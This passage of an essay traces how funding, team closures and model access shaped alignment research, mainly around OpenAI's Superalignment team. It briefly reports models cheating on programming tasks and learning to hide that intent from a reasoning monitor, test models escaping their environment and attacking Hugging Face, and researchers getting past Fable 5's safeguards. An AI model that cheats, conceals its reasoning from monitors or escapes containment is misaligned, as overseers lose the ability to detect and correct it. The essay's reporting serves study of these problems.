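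The organisation has also changed how it finds people. Its grantmakers decided that open competitions left important gaps unfilled, so they now put more effort into choosing a gap, finding a founder and helping that person start an organisation. Their examples include a scorecard for AI companies and technology for verifying international agreements. They closed the request for proposals to make time for this work. A researcher with an unfashionable idea may find it harder to get funding this way than through an open competition, even with 25 times as much money available as in the 2025 call, because the funder now starts from its own list of needs.

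One reader objected that he could name five organisations able to use another $10 million each. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that some wanted a wider range of donors, some could spend more but not well enough to meet its funding bar, and some were waiting for staff to assess them. As in 2023, the largest funder is short of people to read proposals.

The figures below are rough estimates from mid-2026 for AI safety as a whole, including governance. Some money may be counted twice because funders also give to one another.

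| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Technical safety, governance, training |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Advice to large donors, plus its own AI funds |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Biological and cyber risks, model safety, effects on young people |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, welfare of AI systems, cooperation between them |
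| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Extinction risk, including ways to restrict AI |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Academic research |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million | New fund with general applications |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | Small projects chosen by regrantors |

Coefficient Giving provided about three-quarters of the 2025 total and expects to provide a little over half in 2026. The collapse of a single funder would still be a very large shock, but a researcher who lost a grant would have more funders to apply to than in 2022.

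Governments have also begun funding this research. The US National Science Foundation set aside $20 million for AI safety in 2023 and 2024, a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy. In February 2026 UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, announced the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project, which has £27 million from the government and its partners, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It chose some proposals in mathematics, learning theory and economics, so public money now reaches some theorists whom the 2025 call might not have attracted. However, reviewers scored proposals for feasibility and actionability, which reflects the preference for tractable problems that Wentworth complains about.

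Industry money has gone mainly to testing. The AI Safety Fund, a pool of more than $10 million backed by AI companies, chose its latest projects from over 100 proposals. The projects listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* include evaluations of cyberattack skills and of agents that might cause large-scale harm.

### How far the winners moved

| Grantee | Earlier work | Paid to work on | Distance |
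|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Arora | Theory of deep learning | Theory of weak-to-strong generalization | Short |
| Ho | Machine learning with human input | Weak human supervision | Short |
| Narasimhan | Building language agents | Testing language agents | Short |
| Neubig | Building coding agents | Testing agents on office work | Short |
| Feng | How models mislead their supervisors | The same | None |
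| Brantley | Reinforcement learning | Deception in AI systems | Probably moderate |
| Sun and Chen | Optimisation algorithms | Exploring alignment | Long |

Universities announce awards to professors more readily than fellowships to students, so the table under-represents newcomers. Still, the established researchers mostly moved only a short way from their previous topics, as Myers's price of $1 million a year would predict. The Fast Grants averaged about $200,000 each over their whole term. Grants of that size could hardly have drawn a professor into a distant subject, and OpenAI seems to have funded professors who already worked on something close to its topic.

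The last row is different because the money was explicitly for a change of subject. Open Philanthropy gave Princeton $500,000 over four years so that two doctoral students, Jennifer Sun and Xinyi Chen, could explore moving from optimisation algorithms to alignment. That is $125,000 a year for two people, an eighth of Myers's price for moving one scientist. They were students with a supervisor, and the grant also covered teaching and a new course, so they could try the subject without giving up a laboratory or a reputation.

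Nobody in the table came from agent foundations. The calls expanded prosaic alignment work mainly by recruiting from machine learning, which had far more potential recruits.

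## The closing of OpenAI's safety teams, 2024 and 2026

AI companies support alignment research with salaries, computing power and working time, and can withdraw one while continuing the others. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which had run the Fast Grants, and moved its members to other jobs in the company. In February 2026 it closed a smaller team called Mission Alignment. That August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also closed Preparedness, the team that assessed its models for catastrophic risks, but OpenAI denies this.

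Employees who are reassigned when their team closes keep their pay but lose their colleagues, their computing power and their *mandate*, meaning the company's permission to spend working hours on a topic. Kettnaker, by contrast, could no longer pay his fees when he lost his FTX money, but nobody told him to study something else. If reassigned employees drop the agenda, a loss of income can't be the reason. If they resign to continue it elsewhere, they probably care about it, though higher pay at the next employer could also explain the move.

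When a researcher changes topic inside the company, the reason is harder to interpret. They may have lost interest, or a new manager may have assigned them other work. Some agendas also need models that only a few companies have, so a researcher who wants to continue might be unable to do so alone.

### A plan to automate alignment research

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI much more intelligent than people.

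The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human expert, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. The automated researchers would align a somewhat more capable system, which would help align the next one, so people would have to align only the first. Leike argued that judging alignment research is easier than producing it, so people could check the system's proposals. Critics objected that an AI able to do this research could probably also speed up the development of more capable models, perhaps so much that no one could align them in time.

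To align the first automated researcher, the team needed a way to train a model on tasks that people can't grade reliably. One approach was scalable oversight. For example, Leike and several colleagues trained a version of GPT-4 to point out bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. OpenAI found that reviewers who used it did better than unaided reviewers 60% of the time.

The other approach was weak-to-strong generalisation, which Li and Arora later studied with a Fast Grant. The team used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman AI. It first trained the small model on correct answers, then trained the large model on the small model's answers, mistakes included. For comparison, it also trained a copy of the large model on the correct answers. The result is a single measure:

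performance gap recovered = (student's score − weak supervisor's score) / (score with correct answers − weak supervisor's score)

In a hypothetical example, the weak supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the large model gets 90% after training on correct answers, and the student gets 75%. The student has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or half, of the gap. In the team's experiments, GPT-4 also recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when it learned from a model the size of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% when the team encouraged it to keep its own confident answers where the two models disagreed. Simple training worked much less well for predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the task closest to how companies align models.

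A model trained this way might still be misaligned, so the team also planned to check it by searching automatically for inputs that made it misbehave and by using automated interpretability. Shortly before the team formed, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write a short explanation of what each neuron in GPT-2 responds to. They then scored each explanation by how closely a model could predict the neuron's activity from the explanation alone. Most of the explanations scored poorly. Finally, the team meant to train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to see whether its methods would catch them.

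All of this work was prosaic alignment. OpenAI called the problem "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and told successful machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment that it was time to switch. Like the targeted grants, the team therefore drew people into alignment from a neighbouring field. What happened to them can help us judge how firmly people hold a prosaic agenda, but not whether money turns theorists into experimenters.

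### Twenty per cent of what?

OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over the next four years. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz wrote in The New Yorker in 2026 that this was potentially worth more than a billion dollars (quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*). Spread over four years, a billion dollars would be about five times as much per year as Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023.

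OpenAI's Superalignment team never received the 20% of computing power it had been promised, according to six people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and the team's budget was far below the promised amount. Researchers could ask for more capacity between budgets, but executives routinely refused. Kahn's sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions.

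Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told Farrow and Marantz that the team got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power, and a researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. When Leike complained, Murati told him to stop pressing, saying the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes.

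The 1–2% and the 20% are shares of different totals. The promise was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company kept buying more. One of Kahn's sources also said nobody ever told the team whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and was using 200 a year later. The team's 1–2% would then be 2 to 4 units, which is 10–20% of the promise on the most generous reading and 40–80% on the "5% a year" reading. All of Kahn's sources still said that the team got nothing close to 20% of the original amount. OpenAI did not publish the figures that would have settled the matter.

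When they made the promise, OpenAI's managers also seem to have thought that alignment researchers cared about more than pay. Otherwise they would have had little reason to offer them computing power for a particular agenda. Leike told Farrow and Marantz that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool". In OpenAI's early years, too, programmers had accepted significant pay cuts to join what they understood to be a non-profit working for everyone's benefit.

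The shortage makes it hard to say when the funding shock happened. Five of Kahn's sources said it grew worse after November 2023, when the board, including Sutskever, dismissed chief executive Sam Altman and then had to take him back. Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its computing budget. Another source said the problem had existed from the start. Either way, unlike FTX's grantees, the team's members had months of warning before the closure, and some of those who left might have been looking for other jobs since the winter.

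### The closure and the explanations for it

In mid-May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving, and Leike resigned within days. OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes Leike as saying that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever wrote a friendlier farewell, saying he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI.

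OpenAI said it was moving the researchers into its wider research organisation. In a reply to Leike, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, promised rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less work on methods for future ones. If he was right, the closure changed the researchers' assigned work as well as their place in the company.

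There is a reasonable case for merging the teams. AI safety experts told The Information that separating Superalignment from OpenAI's other research might have been a mistake from the beginning, partly because it can set the two groups against each other. Google and Meta had also dispersed safety teams, and Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that all the companies made a similar argument, that safety work belongs throughout the company. Critics answered that a dedicated team is the best way to get safety work resources and a voice in decisions. Superalignment's history weakens that argument, because it was a dedicated team that was publicly promised chips and still couldn't get them. It doesn't support the companies' argument much either, since safety researchers who have to compete with product teams for the same machines may do no better after a merger.

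Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, argued that Sutskever and Leike would have resigned only if OpenAI had really abandoned its commitment to safety. Their skills would have earned them equally prestigious and well-paid work on making OpenAI's models more capable. OpenAI was also arguably the best place in the world to study alignment, because it had the best models.

The same argument, if it works, is evidence about their motives, because people who only wanted money and status would have stayed. But it assumes that leaving meant giving up money and status. Salib wrote on 22 May, and on 28 May Leike announced that he had joined Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, to lead a team working on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research.

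Employees who left OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company or refused to sign its exit agreement. Altman said OpenAI had never enforced this clause and would change the terms. The clause probably kept some people from explaining why they left, and it is one reason Kahn's sources wanted to remain anonymous.

### Eight authors before and after

OpenAI's announcement names only Leike, Sutskever and Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner had come from the FTX Future Fund. The weak-to-strong paper lists more names, and the table tracks eight of its authors.

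| Researcher | Work before the closure | Work afterwards | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Training models from human feedback; scalable oversight | The same problems, as leader of the Scalable Alignment team | Anthropic |
| Collin Burns | Finding out what a model knows without human-labelled answers | Training models without human-labelled answers | Anthropic |
| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | Training a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check | Alignment research | Anthropic |
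| Leo Gao | Interpretability | Interpretability | OpenAI |
| Bowen Baker | Agents that learn by trial and error, then weak-to-strong generalisation | Using one model to monitor another's written reasoning | OpenAI |
| Manas Joglekar | Weak-to-strong generalisation | Training models to admit when they have broken instructions | OpenAI |
| Ilya Sutskever | Large neural networks, then weak-to-strong generalisation | Little published | Safe Superintelligence, his own company |
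| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Weak-to-strong generalisation | Essays on AI and national security; investing | His own firm |

Six of the eight stayed in alignment research. Aschenbrenner most clearly left research, but the closure can't have caused this because OpenAI had dismissed him a month earlier. Sutskever is hard to classify because his new company, Safe Superintelligence, has said little about its methods. According to Fortune (2026), he raised $1 billion for it in 2024. Its name describes a goal close to his old team's, but outsiders can't tell whether he kept that team's agenda.

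Burns changed topic the least. As a doctoral student he published a method for finding out whether a language model internally represents a statement as true, without supplying any right answers. At OpenAI he led the weak-to-strong paper, on how to bring out knowledge that a model has and its supervisor lacks. At Anthropic he and Leike contributed to *Unsupervised Elicitation* (2025), which presents a method for training a model on labels it has produced itself, chosen because they are consistent with one another. All three projects address versions of one problem, which he chose before any company was paying him.

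Even so, he and Leike never had to choose between the agenda and a good salary. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI in 2020, and the two companies had similar ideas about which research was worth paying for. When a rival offers to pay someone to do the same work, both the evidence account and the incentive account predict that the person will carry on. A better test would be a researcher whose next employer wanted different work, and nobody who moved to Anthropic was in that position.

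The people who stayed at OpenAI are more informative because their mandate changed while their employer and pay did not. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists no successor to Superalignment at OpenAI and no public alignment agenda, although the company still had several safety teams. Gao still kept working on interpretability. In 2024 he worked on separating the activity inside GPT-4 into millions of simpler features, and in 2025 he trained small language models with most of their internal connections removed so that people could trace how they work. Small models need little computing power, which may be one reason this work could continue without the team.

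Baker and Joglekar moved further from Superalignment's agenda. In a 2025 paper, Baker and colleagues found that a weaker model, GPT-4o, could often catch a stronger one cheating on programming tasks by reading the reasoning it wrote out before answering. But when they penalised the stronger model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it learned to hide its intentions and often kept cheating. Joglekar and colleagues trained models to follow an answer with a separate "confession", which is rewarded only for honesty. Both papers deal with models that OpenAI was already selling or about to sell, as we would expect from Altman and Brockman's emphasis on testing. They also partly continue the old agenda, since Superalignment was studying how weaker models could supervise stronger ones.

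The researchers who left are a rough comparison group. In the spring of 2025, within weeks of Baker's paper, Leike and two other former OpenAI researchers, John Schulman and Jonathan Uesato, co-wrote an Anthropic paper on a closely related question. It found that models often don't mention, in their written reasoning, the hints that influenced their answers. So people who stayed and people who left took up the same new topic at about the same time. The most likely common cause is that both companies now had models with long written reasoning, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. Neither the closure nor the change of employer explains this shared interest well, though I wouldn't rule out commercial interest, because both companies were selling these models.

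Comparing papers may also miss unpublished work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, described a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish about the risks of very advanced AI. If he is right, the published work of those who stayed partly reflects what the company was willing to release, and some of them may have continued the old agenda without publishing anything on it.

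### Nearly half the safety staff

Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that of about 30 people who had been working on the safety of very advanced AI, only about 16 were left by August 2024. The 30 included people outside Superalignment, such as Kokotajlo himself. He thought people were "individually giving up" and not acting together, but he couldn't speak for all of them.

Those who left included Burns, Kirchner, Schulman, Uesato, Jeffrey Wu, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov. Wu and Bills had worked on the GPT-2 neuron explanations. Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said he was moving to Anthropic to concentrate more on alignment. About six months later he moved again, to Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by Murati. His moves show that a single job change soon after a shock can be a poor guide to someone's work a year later.

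Losing 14 of 30 people in a few months is a lot, but nobody has compared it with departures from OpenAI's other research teams. Other senior people were also leaving, including Murati and two leading researchers, who announced their departures on the same day in September. Estimating the effect of the closure would require the departure rate for non-safety research staff before and after May 2024.

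Kokotajlo also said that some former Superalignment members had moved to teams that let them work on similar projects. This fits Altman's claim that he can rarely direct researchers. "They're going to work on what they're going to work on," he said in a remark quoted by Arb Research. The history of Superalignment suggests that his claim is only partly true, since refusing the team computing power was enough to stop its more ambitious experiments without executives having to forbid its agenda.

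### Mission Alignment, February 2026

OpenAI formed the Mission Alignment team in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam, who had joined as an intern in 2017. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, which broke the news of the closure, the team's purpose was to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone. Data Phoenix reports that it explained the mission to staff and the public, and was supposed to keep the company's internal operations consistent with it. Despite its name, the team did not mainly do alignment research.

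Platformer reported that OpenAI had transferred seven employees to other teams. According to Çıtak (2026), a spokesperson confirmed the move, put the number at six or seven, and said the employees would do similar work in their new roles. OpenAI presented the change as a routine reorganisation. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist", studying how advanced AI would change the world.

Critics saw this as another step away from safety. In *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, a report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) calls Achiam's new post nominal and says that he lost the power to review products before launch. In July 2026, five months after the closure, Achiam announced that he was leaving OpenAI. He gave no specific reason and said that he had been thinking about it for a long time. He thought he could pursue the same mission outside a leading company now that the whole world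 knew what AI could become.

This closure provides very little evidence about how researchers choose agendas. The team was tiny, its work was mostly communication and oversight, and nobody has published a list of its members' projects from before and after the closure. Achiam began as an alignment researcher, with a doctorate on how AI systems can learn by trial and error without causing damage in the process. But he had left that topic well before 2026, while he was still working at OpenAI.

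### Preparedness, August 2026

Preparedness had the more technical job of finding out whether new models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set the team up in 2023 to test models before release. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI moved him to another research role in 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down, and the newsletter Obsolete quotes his announcement that he had become an intern so he could write code again after 11 years.

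In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut down its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in other teams. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget then corrected its story and apologised in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026). Engadget said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team.

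According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Constantin points out that nobody disputes that different senior people are responsible for different risks. The disagreement is over whether these people still amount to a team. Constantin thinks the real loss is that no single group now has the whole picture, which is serious if a model's skills in two areas are more dangerous together than apart.

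OpenAI reportedly described the change to its Preparedness team as streamlining before it sold shares to the public, after Altman had asked employees to cut back on side projects. Critics noticed that it came shortly after models OpenAI was testing had escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* puts the decision only days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. But the change looks more like part of a wider reorganisation than a reaction to the attack. Earlier in July, according to Stan's (2026) *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, the company had merged safety with research under a new vice president, and the previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving.

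Nobody appears to have lost a job, and the same kinds of testing continue. Most of the staff kept their topic and got a different manager, so the shock was weaker for them than the end of Superalignment. A few months is also too short to compare papers.

Mądry's earlier case is a little more useful. Before he joined OpenAI, his university group studied how particular training examples affect what a model learns. Arb Research's list of OpenAI's 2025 output includes a paper he wrote with two co-authors on whether those effects are the same in small and large models. So he was publishing on his earlier subject after his mandate to test for catastrophic risks ended, like the scientists who returned to their old interests when a themed grant ran out. He may never have stopped, though, since a professor's students can continue a line of work while he is busy elsewhere.

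Doing the same for the rest of the team would be difficult. Much of OpenAI's public safety work now appears in system cards, the long reports it publishes with new models, and individual papers would show only part of a tester's work.

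## Gaining and losing access to models and research tools

OpenAI's Superalignment researchers had salaries and a mandate to study alignment, but not the computing power the company had promised them. Researchers outside the companies depend on others even more, because most can't afford to train a large language model. They experiment on models that companies let them use, and a company can change its terms at any time. Theorists don't have this problem, because their work doesn't require access to a model.

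This suggests a third reason for the move to prosaic work, besides evidence and incentives. Easier access to models lowers the cost of experiments but not of theory, so some people may switch even if their pay and opinions stay the same. Economists have measured similar effects in two other fields, after researchers gained access to genetically engineered mice in one and a cheap motion sensor in the other.

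### Patented mice

Biologists study human diseases in genetically altered mice. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two methods of making them. The Onco method inserts a gene that makes a mouse prone to cancer or another disease, and the Cre-lox method turns off a gene in a chosen tissue or organ. DuPont's licence required laboratories to report their progress every year, limited the sharing of mice, and gave DuPont a share of the revenue from any resulting product. Very few universities signed. A laboratory could make its own mouse, but this took at least 18 months and might still have infringed the patents.

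After years of complaints from scientists, the NIH negotiated agreements with DuPont that gave academics free use of Cre-lox mice from July 1998 and Onco mice from July 1999. Murray, Aghion and colleagues treated the agreements as a natural experiment in *Of Mice and Academics* (2009). Their main comparison group was knock-out mice, which lack a particular gene. The University of Utah never enforced its patent on the knock-out method, so access to these mice stayed the same.

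Researchers who use a mouse normally cite the scientific article that introduced it. Murray and colleagues followed citations to 2,171 such articles until 2006. Of these articles, 130 described Onco or Cre-lox mice. After the agreements, annual citations to those 130 rose by 30% compared with the others. The increase was 22% in the first three years after a two-year adjustment period and 43% after that.

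Newcomers accounted for most of the growth. Citations by senior authors who had never cited the mouse before rose by 38%, while the 13% rise among earlier users was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Research subjects also changed. Keywords that had never appeared with a mouse before became 26% more common, while familiar keywords did not. An indexing service assigns these keywords, so it is less likely that authors were only describing old work in new terms.

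The kind of research that grew depended on how DuPont had restricted each type of mouse. Scientists could already get Onco mice from the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier, but they risked a lawsuit, especially if their research was applied. After the agreement, citations to Onco mice rose by 57% in applied journals, with no significant change in basic journals. Cre-lox mice had been hard to get, and citations to them in basic journals more than doubled, although this result comes from only 28 articles. The published version, *Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Murray and colleagues, 2016), adds that easier access did not reduce the creation of new mice.

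Murray and colleagues explain the growth without assuming that anyone earned more or changed their mind. In their model, academics choose their own projects, and some who begin a line of research would rather do something else. In simplified form:

chance that someone pursues a line = α + (1 − α) × φ

α is the chance that the scientist who began the line of research wants to continue it, and φ is the chance that an outsider takes it up if the scientist doesn't. Suppose α is 40%. If outsiders can't get the mouse, φ is zero and the line has a 40% chance of continuing. If open access raises φ to 25%, the chance becomes 55%, even though scientists' pay and tastes haven't changed.

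However, the study counted authors as "new" if they were new to a particular mouse, and they may have studied the same disease for years with another one. Taking up a new tool, or even asking a new question with it, is a smaller step than giving up a research agenda.

### A games accessory in the laboratory

Microsoft launched Kinect in November 2010 as an accessory that let people play Xbox games by moving their bodies. Computer vision researchers had been using 3D cameras that cost $10,000 to $20,000 and writing much of their own software to interpret the images. Kinect cost $150 and did a large part of that processing itself. Microsoft at first threatened people who modified it, but a week after the launch a Spanish student released free software that let computers read its data.

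In *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (2020), Furman and Teodoridis compared publications in computing and electrical engineering from the four years before and the four years after the launch. They followed 12,549 researchers who had already published on motion sensing and 9,590 who took it up later, and matched both groups to researchers with similar records who never worked on it. They measured topics much as Mancuso and Broström did in Sweden, but with about 50 themes for each year's abstracts.

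| Change after Kinect, compared with matched researchers | Already in motion sensing | Took it up later |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | +9% | +65% |
| Topics covered per year | +8% | +65% |
| New topics since the previous year, weighted by how different they were | +7% | +66% |
| New co-authors per year | +5% | +59% |

The second column exaggerates the effect of Kinect. Furman and Teodoridis defined these outsiders as people who later published on motion sensing, so everyone in the group had changed topic by definition. The outsiders still covered 36% more topics when their motion-sensing papers were left out, but they might have been branching out anyway. The first column, which shows a modest change, is more reliable because those researchers were in the field before the launch.

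The pattern is similar among newcomers. The share of people publishing in the database for the first time who had a motion-sensing paper that year rose from about 1% in 2010 to 2.5% in 2014. This trend has no comparison group, but it fits the idea that a tool most affects people who are choosing a first topic.

Researchers took up Kinect for far less than the $1 million a year in Myers's study. One explanation is that they used it on subjects they already studied, and adding a tool can cost less than changing subjects. For example, a researcher who had worked on sound waves began combining sound and video to detect seizures in infants.

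Kinect also saved researchers from having to write difficult software, and the study can't separate this benefit from the low price. An earlier draft, *The Cost of Research Tools and the Direction of Innovation*, described Kinect's launch as a change in the cost of access, while the published version emphasises automation. The two benefits are also hard to separate for language models, because a company that offers one online spares researchers both the expense of training it and the need to know how to train it.

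### Three days' notice

Codex was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on code. OpenAI introduced it in 2021 and let people use it for free during a long test period. Many used it for purposes other than code (Willison, 2023, *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*). On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut off access that Thursday.

AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 computer-science preprints that mentioned Codex in their abstracts, and described this as a probable undercount. OpenAI told Codex users to switch to GPT-3.5. But researchers who repeated a Codex experiment on GPT-3.5 and got a different result could not tell whether the original paper was wrong or the change of model had caused the difference.

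After users complained, OpenAI said it would keep supporting Codex for researchers who applied for access. AI Snake Oil objected that OpenAI alone would decide who counted as a researcher and had not said how long access would last. Control over access gave OpenAI a power over research much like a grantmaker's. AI Snake Oil recommended models that anyone can download, such as BLOOM, and Blankvoort's *The benefits of open-source AI* later used Codex as an example of why such models matter.

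OpenAI's retirement of Codex probably had little effect on anyone's research agenda. Someone studying how language models write programs could study the same question with another model, though they would have to repeat some work. Researchers who studied the internals of models lost nothing, because OpenAI had never given outsiders access to Codex's internals.

### Models that anyone can download

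Someone who uses a model on its owner's servers sends text and gets text back. That is enough to study the model's behaviour, but interpretability researchers also need to examine the calculations in between. They need the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, so that they can run the model themselves, record its internal activity and change parts of it. Companies keep the weights of many of their best models secret, so interpretability research on language models outside these companies depends on which weights developers choose to publish.

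OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, and the smallest version runs on a laptop. In 2023 the non-profit EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of models with copies saved throughout training so that researchers can study how abilities develop. Meta released the more capable Llama 2 the same year. After these releases, independent researchers could do interpretability experiments in their spare time for little more than the price of electricity, so cost was less of a reason to choose theory.

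Even so, the availability of model weights doesn't explain when individual researchers changed direction. The engineer who took up mechanistic interpretability after losing a job at Waymo could have downloaded GPT-2 years earlier. Thomas Kwa did conceptual work at MIRI for a year before moving to experiments, though the weights of several small models were freely available during that time. Access made both moves possible, but a layoff seems to have prompted the first, and the second may have followed a change of opinion about conceptual research.

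Free models may also influence which experiments people choose. A researcher with a laptop can trace how a small model completes a simple sentence, but not how a company's best model plans a long task. Some people who study small models do have other options. Leo Gao, for example, chose to train small models while working at OpenAI.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 went only to a few organisations that defend computer systems. By the next day, researchers were arguing with Anthropic about access. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers and developers had accused the company of "secret sabotage".

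On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from providing either model to foreign nationals. According to Fortune (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

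The government imposed the controls after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

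This was a weak shock for outside alignment researchers. They had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days, so few could have built a project around it, and they could use Opus 4.8 or another company's model while they waited. The interruption would have mattered more to researchers whose experiments needed the most capable model available.

Anthropic trained a new filter that remained after the ban ended. In over 99% of cases it blocks the technique Amazon found, but it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. Anthropic tells users when this happens, but researchers measuring Fable 5's behaviour have to discard those answers or their results will mix two models.

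Anthropic also promised government evaluators earlier access to its models and significant computing power for testing and research. This access works like a targeted funding call because it makes one kind of work easier for the people the company and the government choose.

### Could access alone explain the shift?

The mouse and Kinect cases show that access to research tools can affect what researchers work on, but it is unclear whether this happened in alignment. No published study shows outside researchers changing topic after the Codex retirement, a release of downloadable weights or the 2026 withdrawal.

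The access explanation fits newcomers best. A software engineer with no research agenda can download a model immediately, but might need a year of mathematics before starting on agent foundations. Many would begin with the model even if they had no opinion about which approach was better and no hope of a grant. Since the field roughly doubled in three years, such choices could have substantially raised the share of prosaic alignment work even if no theorists changed topic.

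Access to models explains the choices of established theorists less well. Free access wouldn't address Altair's objection to experiments on today's models, and Kosoy kept her agenda while models became much easier to get. Access should mainly change the choices of theorists who were nearly indifferent between theory and experiments, and nobody knows how many there were.

The effect of ChatGPT's release is also hard to interpret because it gave people a free model to try and new evidence about what language models could do at the same time. The mice are a cleaner case because they were the same animals before and after DuPont relaxed its terms. The nearest equivalent in AI is releasing the weights of a model weaker than the best ones already in use. Llama 2 came out four months after GPT-4 and was less capable, so researchers learned little from it about how far scaling could go. But it let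 outsiders run experiments on a fairly capable model, which had previously required a job at a company.

Company researchers could serve as the comparison group for studying the effect of releasing a model's weights, since they already had the weights of stronger models. If outsiders turned to experiments on model internals faster than company researchers did after a release, access would be a likely reason. Nobody has made this comparison. It would be imperfect because managers influence what company researchers study and some outsiders would have chosen the topic in the hope of being hired.

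Losing access ought to have the opposite effect, but the two losses in alignment were too short to test this, and the mouse and Kinect studies cover only gains. Researchers who have learned to run experiments keep that skill when they lose a model, so they probably switch to another model more often than they return to theory.

Even a perfect count would leave some doubt about the role of money. Free access to a model is in effect a small grant that only experimenters can use, and unfunded researchers receive it too. If unfunded researchers moved toward prosaic work as fast as funded ones did, the reason could be cheaper experiments rather than the evidence about language models.

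## Changes of agenda that no loss of money forced

Some alignment researchers have changed course while they could still get paid for their existing work. A researcher who gives up a salary or shares to do other work probably isn't doing it for the money, so these cases can show what people prefer to do even when it pays less. The evidence account predicts that people who leave a company will continue the same agenda elsewhere, and the incentive account predicts that some will drop it. But people also resign over a company's customers or leaders, and several of the best-known departures had little to do with research.

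### Two OpenAI researchers turn to theory

Paul Christiano introduced the term "prosaic" alignment in 2016. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work on training models from human feedback. In *Announcing the alignment research center* (April 2021), he said he was working full-time on ARC, the theory group that later returned its FTX grant.

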